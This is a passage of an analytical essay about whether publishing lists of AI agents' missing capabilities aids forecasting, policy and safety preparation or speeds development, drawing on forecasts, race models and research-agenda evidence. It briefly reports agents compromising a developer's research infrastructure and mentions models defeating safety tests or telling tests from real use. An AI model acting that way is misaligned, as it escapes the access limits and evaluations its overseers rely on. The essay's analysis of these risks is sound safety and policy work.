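A gap that needs a new insight, such as continual learning, could still close soon, especially if AI systems begin to supply some of the ideas. But even if ideas came faster, that wouldn't make the year of a particular breakthrough easier to predict.

Armstrong and Sotala noted another handicap for people predicting AI, which was that nobody knew which insights it required. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was already stated and lacked only a proof. A good list partly removes this handicap, because "learn a client's preferences over a year and get better at serving them" is at least a stated problem. It also lets a forecaster give narrow date ranges to the gaps that need only more work and a wide one to the gap that needs a new idea. The forecast for the whole system will still have a wide range, but its readers will know where the uncertainty comes from.

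### Forecasts from gaps and forecasts from trends

Instead of adding up gaps, forecasters can extend a trend to the point where agents could do a whole job. METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would take. If extending a trend works as well as using a list, there is much less reason to publish lists.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman coder is narrower than a general agent. The forecast supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

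For the gap method, Lifland and Jurkovic started from a benchmark of AI research tasks that they expected models to master soon. They then listed what a system that had mastered it still could not do. Each gap had a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps had to close in order and the times needed to close them could be added. The table gives two sets of median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The second set is from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

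| Remaining gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialising in the work of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

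The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are only a rough guide to the modelled totals, because the time needed to close a gap can exceed its estimate by much more than it can fall below it, and because AI speeds up its own development in the model. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were positively correlated, since whatever makes one hard to close probably makes the others hard too.

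The table shows that FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about long tasks, and that by far their largest difference was over work without ready-made feedback. Forecasts that gave only a year would not have shown this. The forecasters could settle part of the disagreement by giving agents a vague request and no tests, then seeing how they do.

The method did not produce more agreement about the date, however. In April 2025 Lifland's median year was 2027 from the trend and 2028 from the gaps. A month later, after feedback from critics, he moved both dates two years later, to 2029 and 2030. Jurkovic got 2027 from both methods, while FutureSearch got 2032 from the gaps. Switching methods therefore changed a forecaster's median by at most a year, while forecasters differed from each other by up to five. Nobody can tell which method is more accurate until someone builds a superhuman coder.

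The trend method also depends on a judgement about what is missing. A forecaster has to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can do everything an engineer does. Lifland's median was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Those answers are more than six doublings apart, or over two years of progress at the rate they assumed. A trend is good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show what task length is enough. A list of remaining gaps is one way to argue about that.

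Members of the team have since relied more on trends. In an interview on episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled that the date in *AI 2027* came from lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's view of one missing ability. In 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks, where it has to notice mistakes, judge its own progress and change its approach, and that much more training of the right kind might be enough to fix this. When METR published its trend, the team found it the most useful basis for a forecast, despite its flaws. Their median dates later slipped by about one to three years.

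Trend forecasts have moved considerably too. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. The project's second-quarter update used three trends: the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for all three and acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

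That update provides the best evidence about unlisted gaps. Lifland's 2025 model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for things the model left out. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In 2026, a colleague made a similar correction, lowering the new model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%. The evidence isn't strong, because Lifland is judging his own forecast before the outcome is known, but it suggests that adding up the time needed to overcome known obstacles gives a date that is too early.

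A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* goes further and argues that forecasting from benchmarks and gaps has a poor record in AI, because people have weak intuitions about what a task requires and discover more gaps once AI passes the listed ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general ability than today's are, with the concession that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's forecasters similarly say that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and they put substantial weight on something outside the model causing a long delay.

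Two forecasters can also agree about every entry on a list and still expect AGI decades apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that someone who expects AGI late may expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as others do but consider them a poor measure of progress towards very capable AI. Better estimates of the listed gaps will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the list leaves out.

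Publishing the calculations behind a forecast at least lets people find errors that they couldn't identify from the predicted date alone. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that a bug had made their model overstate how much AI would speed up its own development, which had shifted the model's median forecast by about nine months.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if it would change what someone does. Suppose a government can spend €10 million now on an institute for testing general agents, and that having the institute ready would prevent €40 million of harm if such agents arrive by the end of 2030. If they don't arrive by then, the money is wasted. The institute is worth building if the chance of arrival is above 25%. The government should therefore build it whether the chance is 33%, 55% or 80%, so a better understanding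 of how the five listed gaps depend on one another would not change the decision. Learning about the sixth gap might lower the chance to 16%, which would reverse the decision.

A list can help people prepare even if it gives no dates. Evaluators now test a model before its release and can assume its weights will stay the same afterwards. If models begin to learn continually, a test in March may be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in June. A safety researcher who sees continual learning near the top of a list can start working on ways to retest models in use, whether she expects the gap to close in 2027 or 2032. Researchers can prepare in the same way for the loss of any other safeguard that works only because AI lacks some capability. Helping people prepare seems a stronger reason to publish lists than any improvement in the accuracy of forecast dates.

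Paul Christiano's 2023 case for openness, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, is the most developed argument that such knowledge changes what people do. He reasons that developers who underestimate their systems will spend too little on precautions. How well a company should guard a model against theft, for instance, depends on what a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer can fail by wrongly assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Unless a dramatic accident happens first, he expects evidence of dangerous capabilities to be one of the main things that lead governments to act, and to affect policy more than investment or researchers' interest.

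Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent", and he considered this benefit several times larger than the harm from acceleration. If the risk of a catastrophe were 10%, a 20% cut would lower it to 8%. His estimate was a rough judgement, and he admitted that the effect was hard to quantify.

His argument supports lists of missing capabilities less well than it supports evaluation in general. He wanted to share both the abilities and the limits of current systems, but nearly all his examples of harm involve people who underestimate AI. A list of gaps mostly corrects overestimation. It could also correct underestimation if it showed that very few gaps remained, or if its author also published what models can do.

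OpenAI gives a more political reason for disclosure, which is to inform public debate. In its September 2026 post on research acceleration, it argued that this debate requires people to know how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies, as well as hearing about particular risks and incidents. OpenAI wanted to encourage other companies to disclose their progress and to help the field agree on how to measure it. It also proposed that governments require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself.

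Some of what OpenAI disclosed was about gaps in what agents can do. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' work. A legislator considering whether to require human supervision of AI research needs to know facts like these. On the same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

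The public may not take in the details of what researchers publish. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* got far more attention than he had expected, and that many readers came away with the right broad idea, that superhuman AI could arrive soon. But some fixed on 2027 itself, although his own median was later. Journalists also attributed his model's results to the better-known Kokotajlo, although a label beside the graphs gave Lifland's name. Readers who lose track of whose forecast they are reading are unlikely to remember which of seven gaps accounts for most of the uncertainty.

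### Rules that take effect when a gap closes

Governments and companies can use information about capabilities without forecasting. They can set a capability threshold, a rule that a developer must take certain precautions once a model can do a certain thing. Every such threshold starts as a capability that models still lack, so a list with good tests could supply the conditions for these rules. People could then agree on the rules while the danger is still hypothetical.

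OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, work this way for dangerous abilities such as hacking. On 7 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capabilities. In response, it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing it gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59%.

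The computing power given to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction, so the total hardly changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may shift resources to other research without slowing AI development overall. The rule was meant to make work on a possibly dangerous model more secure, so this result doesn't mean it failed. A government that wanted to slow research would need a different rule.

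An earlier incident had caused a longer interruption. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Christiano had predicted that information would drive policy, with an exception for dramatic accidents, and here the accident did have the larger immediate effect.

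The August restrictions are the closest known example of what supporters of lists hope for. OpenAI had named a dangerous ability in advance, tested for it and acted on the result. But the company acted because a model might have the ability, and it did not need a public list of what general agents still lacked. Even if such a list has changed a policy, the case would be hard to find, because people often respond to "AI can't do this yet" by waiting, and governments seldom record why they did not pass a law.

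### False security and the missing plan

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that measurement would lead to any useful action. In 2023 a funder asked him and others whether it should pay for better measurements of what AI agents could do. He said he had no idea whether the project would do more good than harm. He accepted that people probably need to know what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and leave everyone feeling safer than they should.

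He thought even good tests would not help much, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when they revealed dangerous abilities. He expected developers either to continue until disaster struck, perhaps after training their systems in ways that defeated the tests, or to realise how much trouble they were in and slow down drastically. He therefore preferred hard limits on capabilities straight away. Tests could help set those limits and check that developers kept to them, but he did not expect people to use them that way.

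The *AI 2027* team's experience gives his complaint some support. Lifland says that they tried to write a scenario in which people slowed AI development long enough to make AI safe even if that proved difficult, but they could not make the politics realistic. In the more hopeful ending they published, a delay of a few months happens to be enough. They later worked out in more detail what governments should do, including what rules an international agreement would need.

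Soares's objection is strongest against people who expect a list to protect anyone by itself. It is weaker against publishing early, because plans take years to write and negotiate, and governments will put little effort into planning for a danger they think is remote or can't describe. The August restrictions also show that a company can prepare a response to a particular ability and then carry it out, though securing one company's model is far easier than the task Soares had in mind.

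His worry about false security applies to lists in particular, since people can easily take a list of what AI can't do as a reason to relax. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found that the public tended to think transformative developments in AI unlikely. It similarly warns that this view might lead to too little investment in long-term safety and governance, though it did not measure that effect. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and it is unclear how much they knew about AI. But if people already doubt that big changes are coming, a well-publicised list of ten missing abilities will probably not make them more inclined to prepare.

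AI can be dangerous before it is general. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents still needed frequent help with tasks that take a person half a day, and in the same month the company restricted Astra because it might be dangerously good at hacking. Both facts are in the same post, but someone who read only about the agents' shortcomings could reasonably have concluded that there was plenty of time. An author can avoid giving that impression by stating beside each gap which dangers exist despite it. For example, a model that remembers nothing from one day to the next could still hack into a bank in an afternoon.

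## How naming a gap could speed its closing

A list that helps safety researchers prepare for continual learning could also prompt developers to work on it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. A mistaken entry on the list is therefore not an information hazard, though developers who believed it would waste time on it.

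### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the kind of information shared. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared reader can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. Pointing can do harm because someone with countless options has to find the good ones, and a hint shortens the search. Nonlinear, an incubator, gives the example of capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. People could have poisoned them for years, but the poisonings came all at once after the idea got publicity.

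The five levels of detail at which an author can describe a gap create different hazards:

| What the author publishes | Main hazard | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: something is missing | Almost none | Nothing to act on |
| Name: agents don't learn from experience | Attention, or idea if developers had overlooked the gap | A reason to rank this gap higher |
| Test: a task that shows the gap | Attention, plus data if the questions come with it | A way to tell whether a fix works |
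| Cause: learning stops when training ends | Idea | Fewer wrong approaches to try |
| Method: a module that keeps adjusting the model | Idea, or data if working code comes with it | Part of the solution |

Lists of names and tests are therefore mostly attention hazards. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible, as the first atomic bomb did, can encourage others to copy it. A list of gaps gives less of this encouragement, since it records what nobody has managed to build. But developers hardly need the encouragement, because humans already show that learning from experience is possible.

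A developer who closes a capability gap usually just wants a better product, unlike the enemy looking for a weapon in many of Bostrom's examples. The closest of Bostrom's categories is a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new powers that can lead to bad outcomes whatever anyone intended. The danger of a list therefore depends on whether it helps AI developers as a group reach general agents sooner, not on whether any reader means harm.

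### From a published name to an earlier general agent

For a list to have that effect, five things have to happen:

1. Someone able to work on a gap reads the list, and either learns of the gap or comes to think it more important.
2. People, money or computing power move to that gap.
3. The extra effort is productive.
4. The gap closes sooner than it would have without the list.
5. The gap was on the critical path, meaning that general agents could not arrive until it closed.

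If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about one time in six. Some entries are much more likely than others to fail at a given step. For example, everyone may agree that world modelling is important, but doubling the number of researchers might produce no progress if nobody has a promising approach.

Suppose a gap would take 20 months to close at the current level of effort, and listing it attracts 10% more effort from the start. If progress is proportional to effort, the gap closes after 20 ÷ 1.1 = 18.2 months, which saves 1.8 months. But extra researchers often duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. If progress therefore grows only with the square root of effort, the gap closes after 20 ÷ √1.1 = 19.1 months, which saves 0.9 months.

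That is how much naming one gap speeds up its closing. Progress on general agents can speed up by less, or even slow down. In every row after the second, progress is proportional to effort.

| Situation | Effect on the arrival of general agents |
|---|---|
| This is the last gap, and progress is proportional to effort | 1.8 months sooner |
| This is the last gap, and progress grows with the square root of effort | 0.9 months sooner |
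| Another gap closes after 19 months | 1 month sooner |
| Another gap closes after 24 months | No change |
| Someone else would publish the same list three months later | 0.3 months sooner |
| The extra staff leave another gap that needed 19 months | 1.1 months later |

In the last row, two teams of 100 people work on one gap each. Ten people change teams because of the list, so the gap they leave takes 19 ÷ 0.9 = 21.1 months and becomes the bottleneck. A list that directs developers to the wrong gap could therefore delay general agents.

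Sotala argued that his reasons for doubt would soon occur to other people, and the row about someone else publishing covers that case. Publishing the list three months before someone else does closes the gap only about eight days sooner in this example, because the list raises developers' effort by just a tenth during those months, and they make the extra effort from then on in either case.

The 10% in these examples is made up, and the real figure could be close to zero or, for a neglected gap, far above 10%. Evidence from other sciences and from AI gives some idea of how much public agendas shift effort, and without it the effect is easy to exaggerate. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano points out that progress also depends on trained engineers, hardware, funding and customers, so most single influences can't be very large. He often feels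 that the causes proposed by people who express extreme concern about acceleration would explain "way more than 100% of the variance" in the pace of progress.

### What developers know already

Developers have internal test results, customer complaints and records of failed tasks that no outsider can match. A company that knows its agents finish only 46% of a certain kind of task doesn't need to read an essay to learn that they are unreliable. If its staff have already ranked the gaps correctly, a list fails at the first of the five steps.

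Christiano's best evidence is the history of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a language model write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI's researchers discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3, and others came up with it independently several times within two months of the model's release in 2020. It didn't spread widely then, which he attributes to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. If he is right, a list that named "reasoning in steps" as missing in 2020 would have achieved little, because developers lacked a good enough model. He says much the same about early tools for building agents, which several groups developed independently and which caught on before they worked in practice.

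This evidence is suggestive, but ideas that several people had at once are easier to notice than ideas that nobody had for years. Christiano was also writing in 2023, when he thought progress in language models came mainly from larger scale and general efficiency, and owed little to detailed knowledge of their weaknesses. Since then, companies have spent heavily on training models for particular skills. They have to choose which skills to train, so good information about weaknesses is probably more useful now.

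Nonlinear's review recommends asking how "counterfactually rare" information is, meaning how few other people have it or will soon get it. Information is more likely to be rare if it takes special knowledge to find, if it is counterintuitive, or if few people have much reason to look for it. The observation that agents forget meets none of these conditions, but Bronsdon's finding that an agent with a growing set of notes can do worse than one with no memory was less obvious. Nonlinear also warns that experts tend to assume that what they know is common knowledge, so an author's feeling that "everyone knows this" is weak evidence that they do.

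Even developers who know every weakness of their own models might learn something from a list. A company may know of fifty weaknesses but have the staff to work on only ten, and outsiders could show it that it has chosen the wrong ten or misunderstood one of them. For example, Khoja and Hiscott's article gave developers reason to treat a supposed weakness in reasoning as mostly a weakness in vision. Companies also know less about each other than about themselves. Anthropic evidently thought its competitors had something to learn, because it had METR withhold evidence that might have helped them, though that evidence may not have been about gaps.

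People outside these companies also read a public list, including students choosing a thesis, start-up founders and investors. Christiano accepts that people who have underestimated AI may invest more once they learn what it can do, and he expects this investment to speed up progress more than better-aimed research does. But a list of gaps could also discourage investors. An investor may hold back after reading that ten abilities are missing and nobody knows how to supply them, but may want to fund work on the tenth if the other nine need only routine engineering.

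A public list can also help by showing that people agree about a gap, even if they all knew about the gap already. Suppose three companies each privately believe that memory is the main bottleneck. A firm that sells training material won't spend a year building long tasks for agents to practise on unless it expects several customers. A doctoral student won't choose the topic if she doubts that anyone will read the result. Once a well-known list includes the gap, both can expect others to care about it, and their work helps all three companies. This effect is probably strongest for lists with tests, because groups that use the same test can compare their methods.

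A list that repeats familiar complaints will therefore probably do little harm, because companies already know about those gaps. This reasoning is weaker when an entry would change the order in which companies work on gaps, or when outsiders could close the gap themselves.

### The case for saying almost nothing

Some people who expect advanced AI to be disastrous by default think that nearly all ideas and results about AI should stay private among trusted safety researchers. They argue that aligning a superintelligent AI is much harder than building one, and that far more people and money are devoted to building one. In their view, the outcome depends on which task people finish first, so a publication that helps with both tasks can still do harm.

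Suppose that building such an AI will take 100 months and learning to align it will take 120. The AI then arrives 20 months before researchers know how to align it. If a paper saves developers three months and alignment researchers two, that gap grows to 21 months. On this view, a list should be judged by whether it saves alignment researchers more time than it saves developers. Even research into how models work internally may fail that test, because developers can use the results to build better models.

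Supporters of silence reject the usual excuses for publishing. They argue that an idea that is "already out there" may have reached only some of the people who could use it, and that each repetition reaches a few more. An author with little influence still does some harm, they say, and small harms from many authors add up. They also argue that a warning doesn't make an idea safe, because calling it dangerous tells readers that it is powerful.

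The argument is strongest for gaps that are cheap to close. If closing a gap takes ten times as much computing power as anyone has used before, only a few companies can try, and they have their own researchers to advise them. If a university group could close it by adjusting an existing model for a few thousand dollars, thousands of groups could try, and most of them have never thought about it, so the reply that insiders already know about the gap doesn't address this case. An author who has only identified a gap may not know how much closing it would cost.

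This argument's weak point is that it infers how much each group would gain from the group's size. A thousand engineers who already know that agents don't learn from experience gain nothing from reading it again, while one safety researcher who didn't know might change her plans for the next two years. Christiano thinks that public information about capabilities mostly benefits people outside the field, which would reverse the conclusion for many lists. A general rule of silence would make sense only if authors were very bad at telling familiar gaps from neglected ones, or if wrongly publishing a gap were much worse than wrongly withholding one. Nonlinear's review gives one reason to think it is worse, since an author can publish a secret later but can't make a published idea secret again.

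Silence has drawbacks too. If someone claims to know what general agents lack but refuses to name it, nobody can show him that he is wrong, and people may plan their lives around a bad idea. Bostrom writes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Nobody knows how often this happens, since successful suppression leaves no famous examples. The risk of backfiring is more a reason not to ban lists than a reason to write them, because an essay that its author keeps private attracts no attention.

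### When rivals know how far each other has got

Information about capabilities can increase danger even if it gives no one a new idea, because it may lead developers to take more risks to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

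A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than the advantage a team can gain by cutting corners. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
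|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that test their own models constantly can't realistically choose it. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and neither is always safer. When capabilities are private, weak teams cut corners in the hope of winning. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak, which becomes unlikely when μ is large. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. Publishing is safer in the third row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

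In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, unlike in real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number, m, sets how decisive the race is. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]. A lead of 0.1 in k then gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. When m is low, states gain little from a small lead, so they have less reason to give up safety for it.

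In the plotted example with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that, it was safer for states to know each other's capabilities, because states with very different capabilities learned that they didn't need to race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and American officials believed they were far behind. The United States built missiles quickly and had 40 by 1961, while the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed the Americans down. In contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped up the race by showing the United States that a close rival was ahead, and an American satellite followed within four months. These cases make the model easier to understand but hardly test it, because states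 had many other reasons to race.

A list of missing capabilities could also make a race more decisive, though decisiveness (m) is fixed in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas and high when it is clear how effort leads to success. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent far more on the project and, in their account, relatively less on safety. A list might have a similar effect if it convinced every company that only one particular gap remained, but a list of ten uncertain obstacles would be less likely to do so.

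Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention that top AI laboratories had published their capabilities while continuing to invest in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. In a plain-language summary of their work, they advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

In newer models, companies react to each other over time. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms in this position, whose research becomes more dangerous as it advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops for good, the race ends by a certain point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until a disaster happens. But more openness doesn't always help. When the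 firms only partly trust each other to be rational, finding out somewhat faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and only finding out very fast removes the temptation.

A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms can avoid disaster by keeping to that pace. But a firm can race ahead in secret. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The longer firms can hide their progress, the harder it is to keep both to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms might benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR.

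All four models concern how far each competitor has progressed. A list of abilities that every company's agents lack reveals very little about this, unlike a table of each company's scores, so the models are better evidence about publishing each company's results than about naming shared gaps. An evaluator could also tell rivals how fast a company was advancing without revealing what it had learned. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to that, since METR could publish its main conclusions about risk despite the redactions.

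## Whether public agendas move scientists: funding calls, prizes and lists of problems

A list can help close a gap sooner only if it changes what somebody works on. Researchers have studied how public agendas affect science in medicine, genetics, conservation and chip-making, but they have seldom been able to study a list alone, because people who publish an agenda usually offer something else with it, such as money, prestige or a question whose answer is easy to check. The table shows what came with seven such agendas.

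| Public agenda | Money | Status | Checking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding calls for medical research | Reserved for the topic | Little beyond the grant | Other scientists judge the results |
| Science prizes | Sometimes, for the winner | High | The honoured work is already done |
| Lists of neglected genes | Some, from one programme | Low | Depends on the gene |
| Patients' top-ten questions | Only if a funder adopts a question | Low | Often takes a clinical trial |
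| A hundred conservation questions | None | Some | Hard, because the questions are broad |
| The semiconductor roadmap | Large budgets | High within the industry | Measurable targets with dates |
| Famous mathematical problems | Sometimes | Very high | Experts or a computer can check a proof |

Lists of missing capabilities most resemble the lists for genes, patients and conservation. The evidence that those lists influence scientists is weaker than the evidence for funding calls and prizes.

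### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, usually lets scientists propose whatever they like, but it also issues calls that describe a topic and reserve money for it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something different.

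To measure how different a call was from a scientist's earlier papers, he compared their text using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. The algorithm gives each topic in a document a weight that rises with how often the document mentions it and falls with how common it is in the literature. It then multiplies each topic's weights in the two documents and adds up the results. If the documents mention two topics equally often, but one is a hundred times rarer in the literature, the rarer one adds roughly a hundred times as much to the score. Rare topics count for more because two papers that often mention the dengue virus are probably related, while two that often mention "patients" may have little in common.

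In the paper's online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist whose last paper tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. For a typical NIH applicant, the next project would be about as different from that work as testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer to the old work would be a dengue vaccine trial in rhesus monkeys. One standard deviation further away would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, which is still virology.

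Myers estimates that this scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial. A draft of the paper, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract calls the amount substantial but gives no dollar figure.

Money had some effect, but less than a call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work. On average, there were 5.5 applications for every 10,000 pairings of a scientist with a call. In one version of the analysis, which allows for how much competition each scientist expected, one standard deviation more money added about 4 applications per 10,000 pairings, while one standard deviation more similarity added 17 or 18. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's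 *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The price may overstate the cost of changing direction. NIH staff told Myers that they wrote many calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas where the agency had no active grants. If scientists avoided those areas because they disliked them, part of the extra money paid them for doing unpopular work rather than for changing direction. Requests from Congress push the estimate the other way, because they favor diseases with active lobbies, and research on those diseases often has good scientific prospects too.

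NIH also publishes announcements that describe a topic without reserving money for it. These are much closer to a list of missing capabilities, but Myers left them out because they vary widely in format and often concern training or conferences. His results therefore give only an indirect reason to expect little from a list that offers no money. If scientists need four times the money to make a small move within virology, few will make a larger move without funding.

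However, counting the scientists who move could understate the effect. Myers found that the scientists who won targeted grants seemed to be more productive, possibly by enough to more than offset the extra cost. A public agenda that attracts only a few scientists may therefore still matter if those few are more productive.

### What follows a prize

Prizes bring status to a topic, but often little money. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics. They matched each of these with five topics in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown similarly for ten years in papers, citations and the movement of scientists.

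Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matched topics, attracting 37% more newcomers, and had 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper, which means much of the growth came from people who had no earlier research topic to leave.

Funding doesn't seem to explain the difference. Jin and colleagues had NIH grant data for 2,853 of the topics. The prizewinning topics had received the same amount as their matches or slightly less, and their grants did not increase after the prize. These data cover only one funder and a quarter of the topics, but they suggest that scientists will move towards a topic without extra funding.

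It is less clear that the prizes caused the move. Suppose two topics have identical records up to 1995. That year, one produces a result that excites everyone in the field but has not yet affected the number of papers or citations. A committee from the field gives the topic a prize in 1996, and young scientists rush in. They might have done so without the prize. Matching topics on past growth cannot rule this out, because the committee knew about the result before it affected the counts.

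In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Brian Uzzi says that a prize, rather than money, drives science. But the study itself describes the relationship as non-causal. It also found that topics grew most after prizes for recent work. Uzzi's explanation is that such a prize makes people expect a boom. But committees that reward recent work are also the most likely to pick topics that are already about to boom.

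The results vary a lot around the averages. Only 60% of prizewinning topics grew more than the topics they were matched with, and chance alone would give about half. There were about four topics per award, so some probably had little to do with what the committee meant to honour.

Even if prizes do cause growth in a topic, a list of gaps may not have the same effect. A prize is evidence that a topic has been producing results, whereas an entry on a list of gaps is evidence that people have tried and failed, or have not bothered to try, and either could put a young scientist off.

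### Genes that scientists keep passing over

In genetics, researchers can find neglected but promising genes in public databases and often in their own results. An NIH initiative, for example, identified genes that looked like good targets for Alzheimer's drugs. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) report in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* that 44% of these genes had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. The figure doesn't show how long each gene had been on the list, so some may have had little time to attract attention.

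Richardson and colleagues also looked for the point at which scientists drop neglected genes. They examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. These experiments found changes in 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, most of which were already popular. Later papers that cited the studies also focused on well-known genes. The scientists therefore dropped the neglected genes after their own experiments had picked them out.

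Fear of being ignored does not explain well why scientists neglect less-studied genes, because papers on those genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones since 2001. Convenience seems to matter more. Of 45 possible influences, the best yes-or-no predictor of whether a gene appeared in a paper's title or abstract was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid for it, a ring of DNA that laboratories use in experiments. Richardson and colleagues point out that the plasmids may exist because people already study those genes. But Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that a few chemical, physical and biological properties largely predict how many papers are published about a gene.

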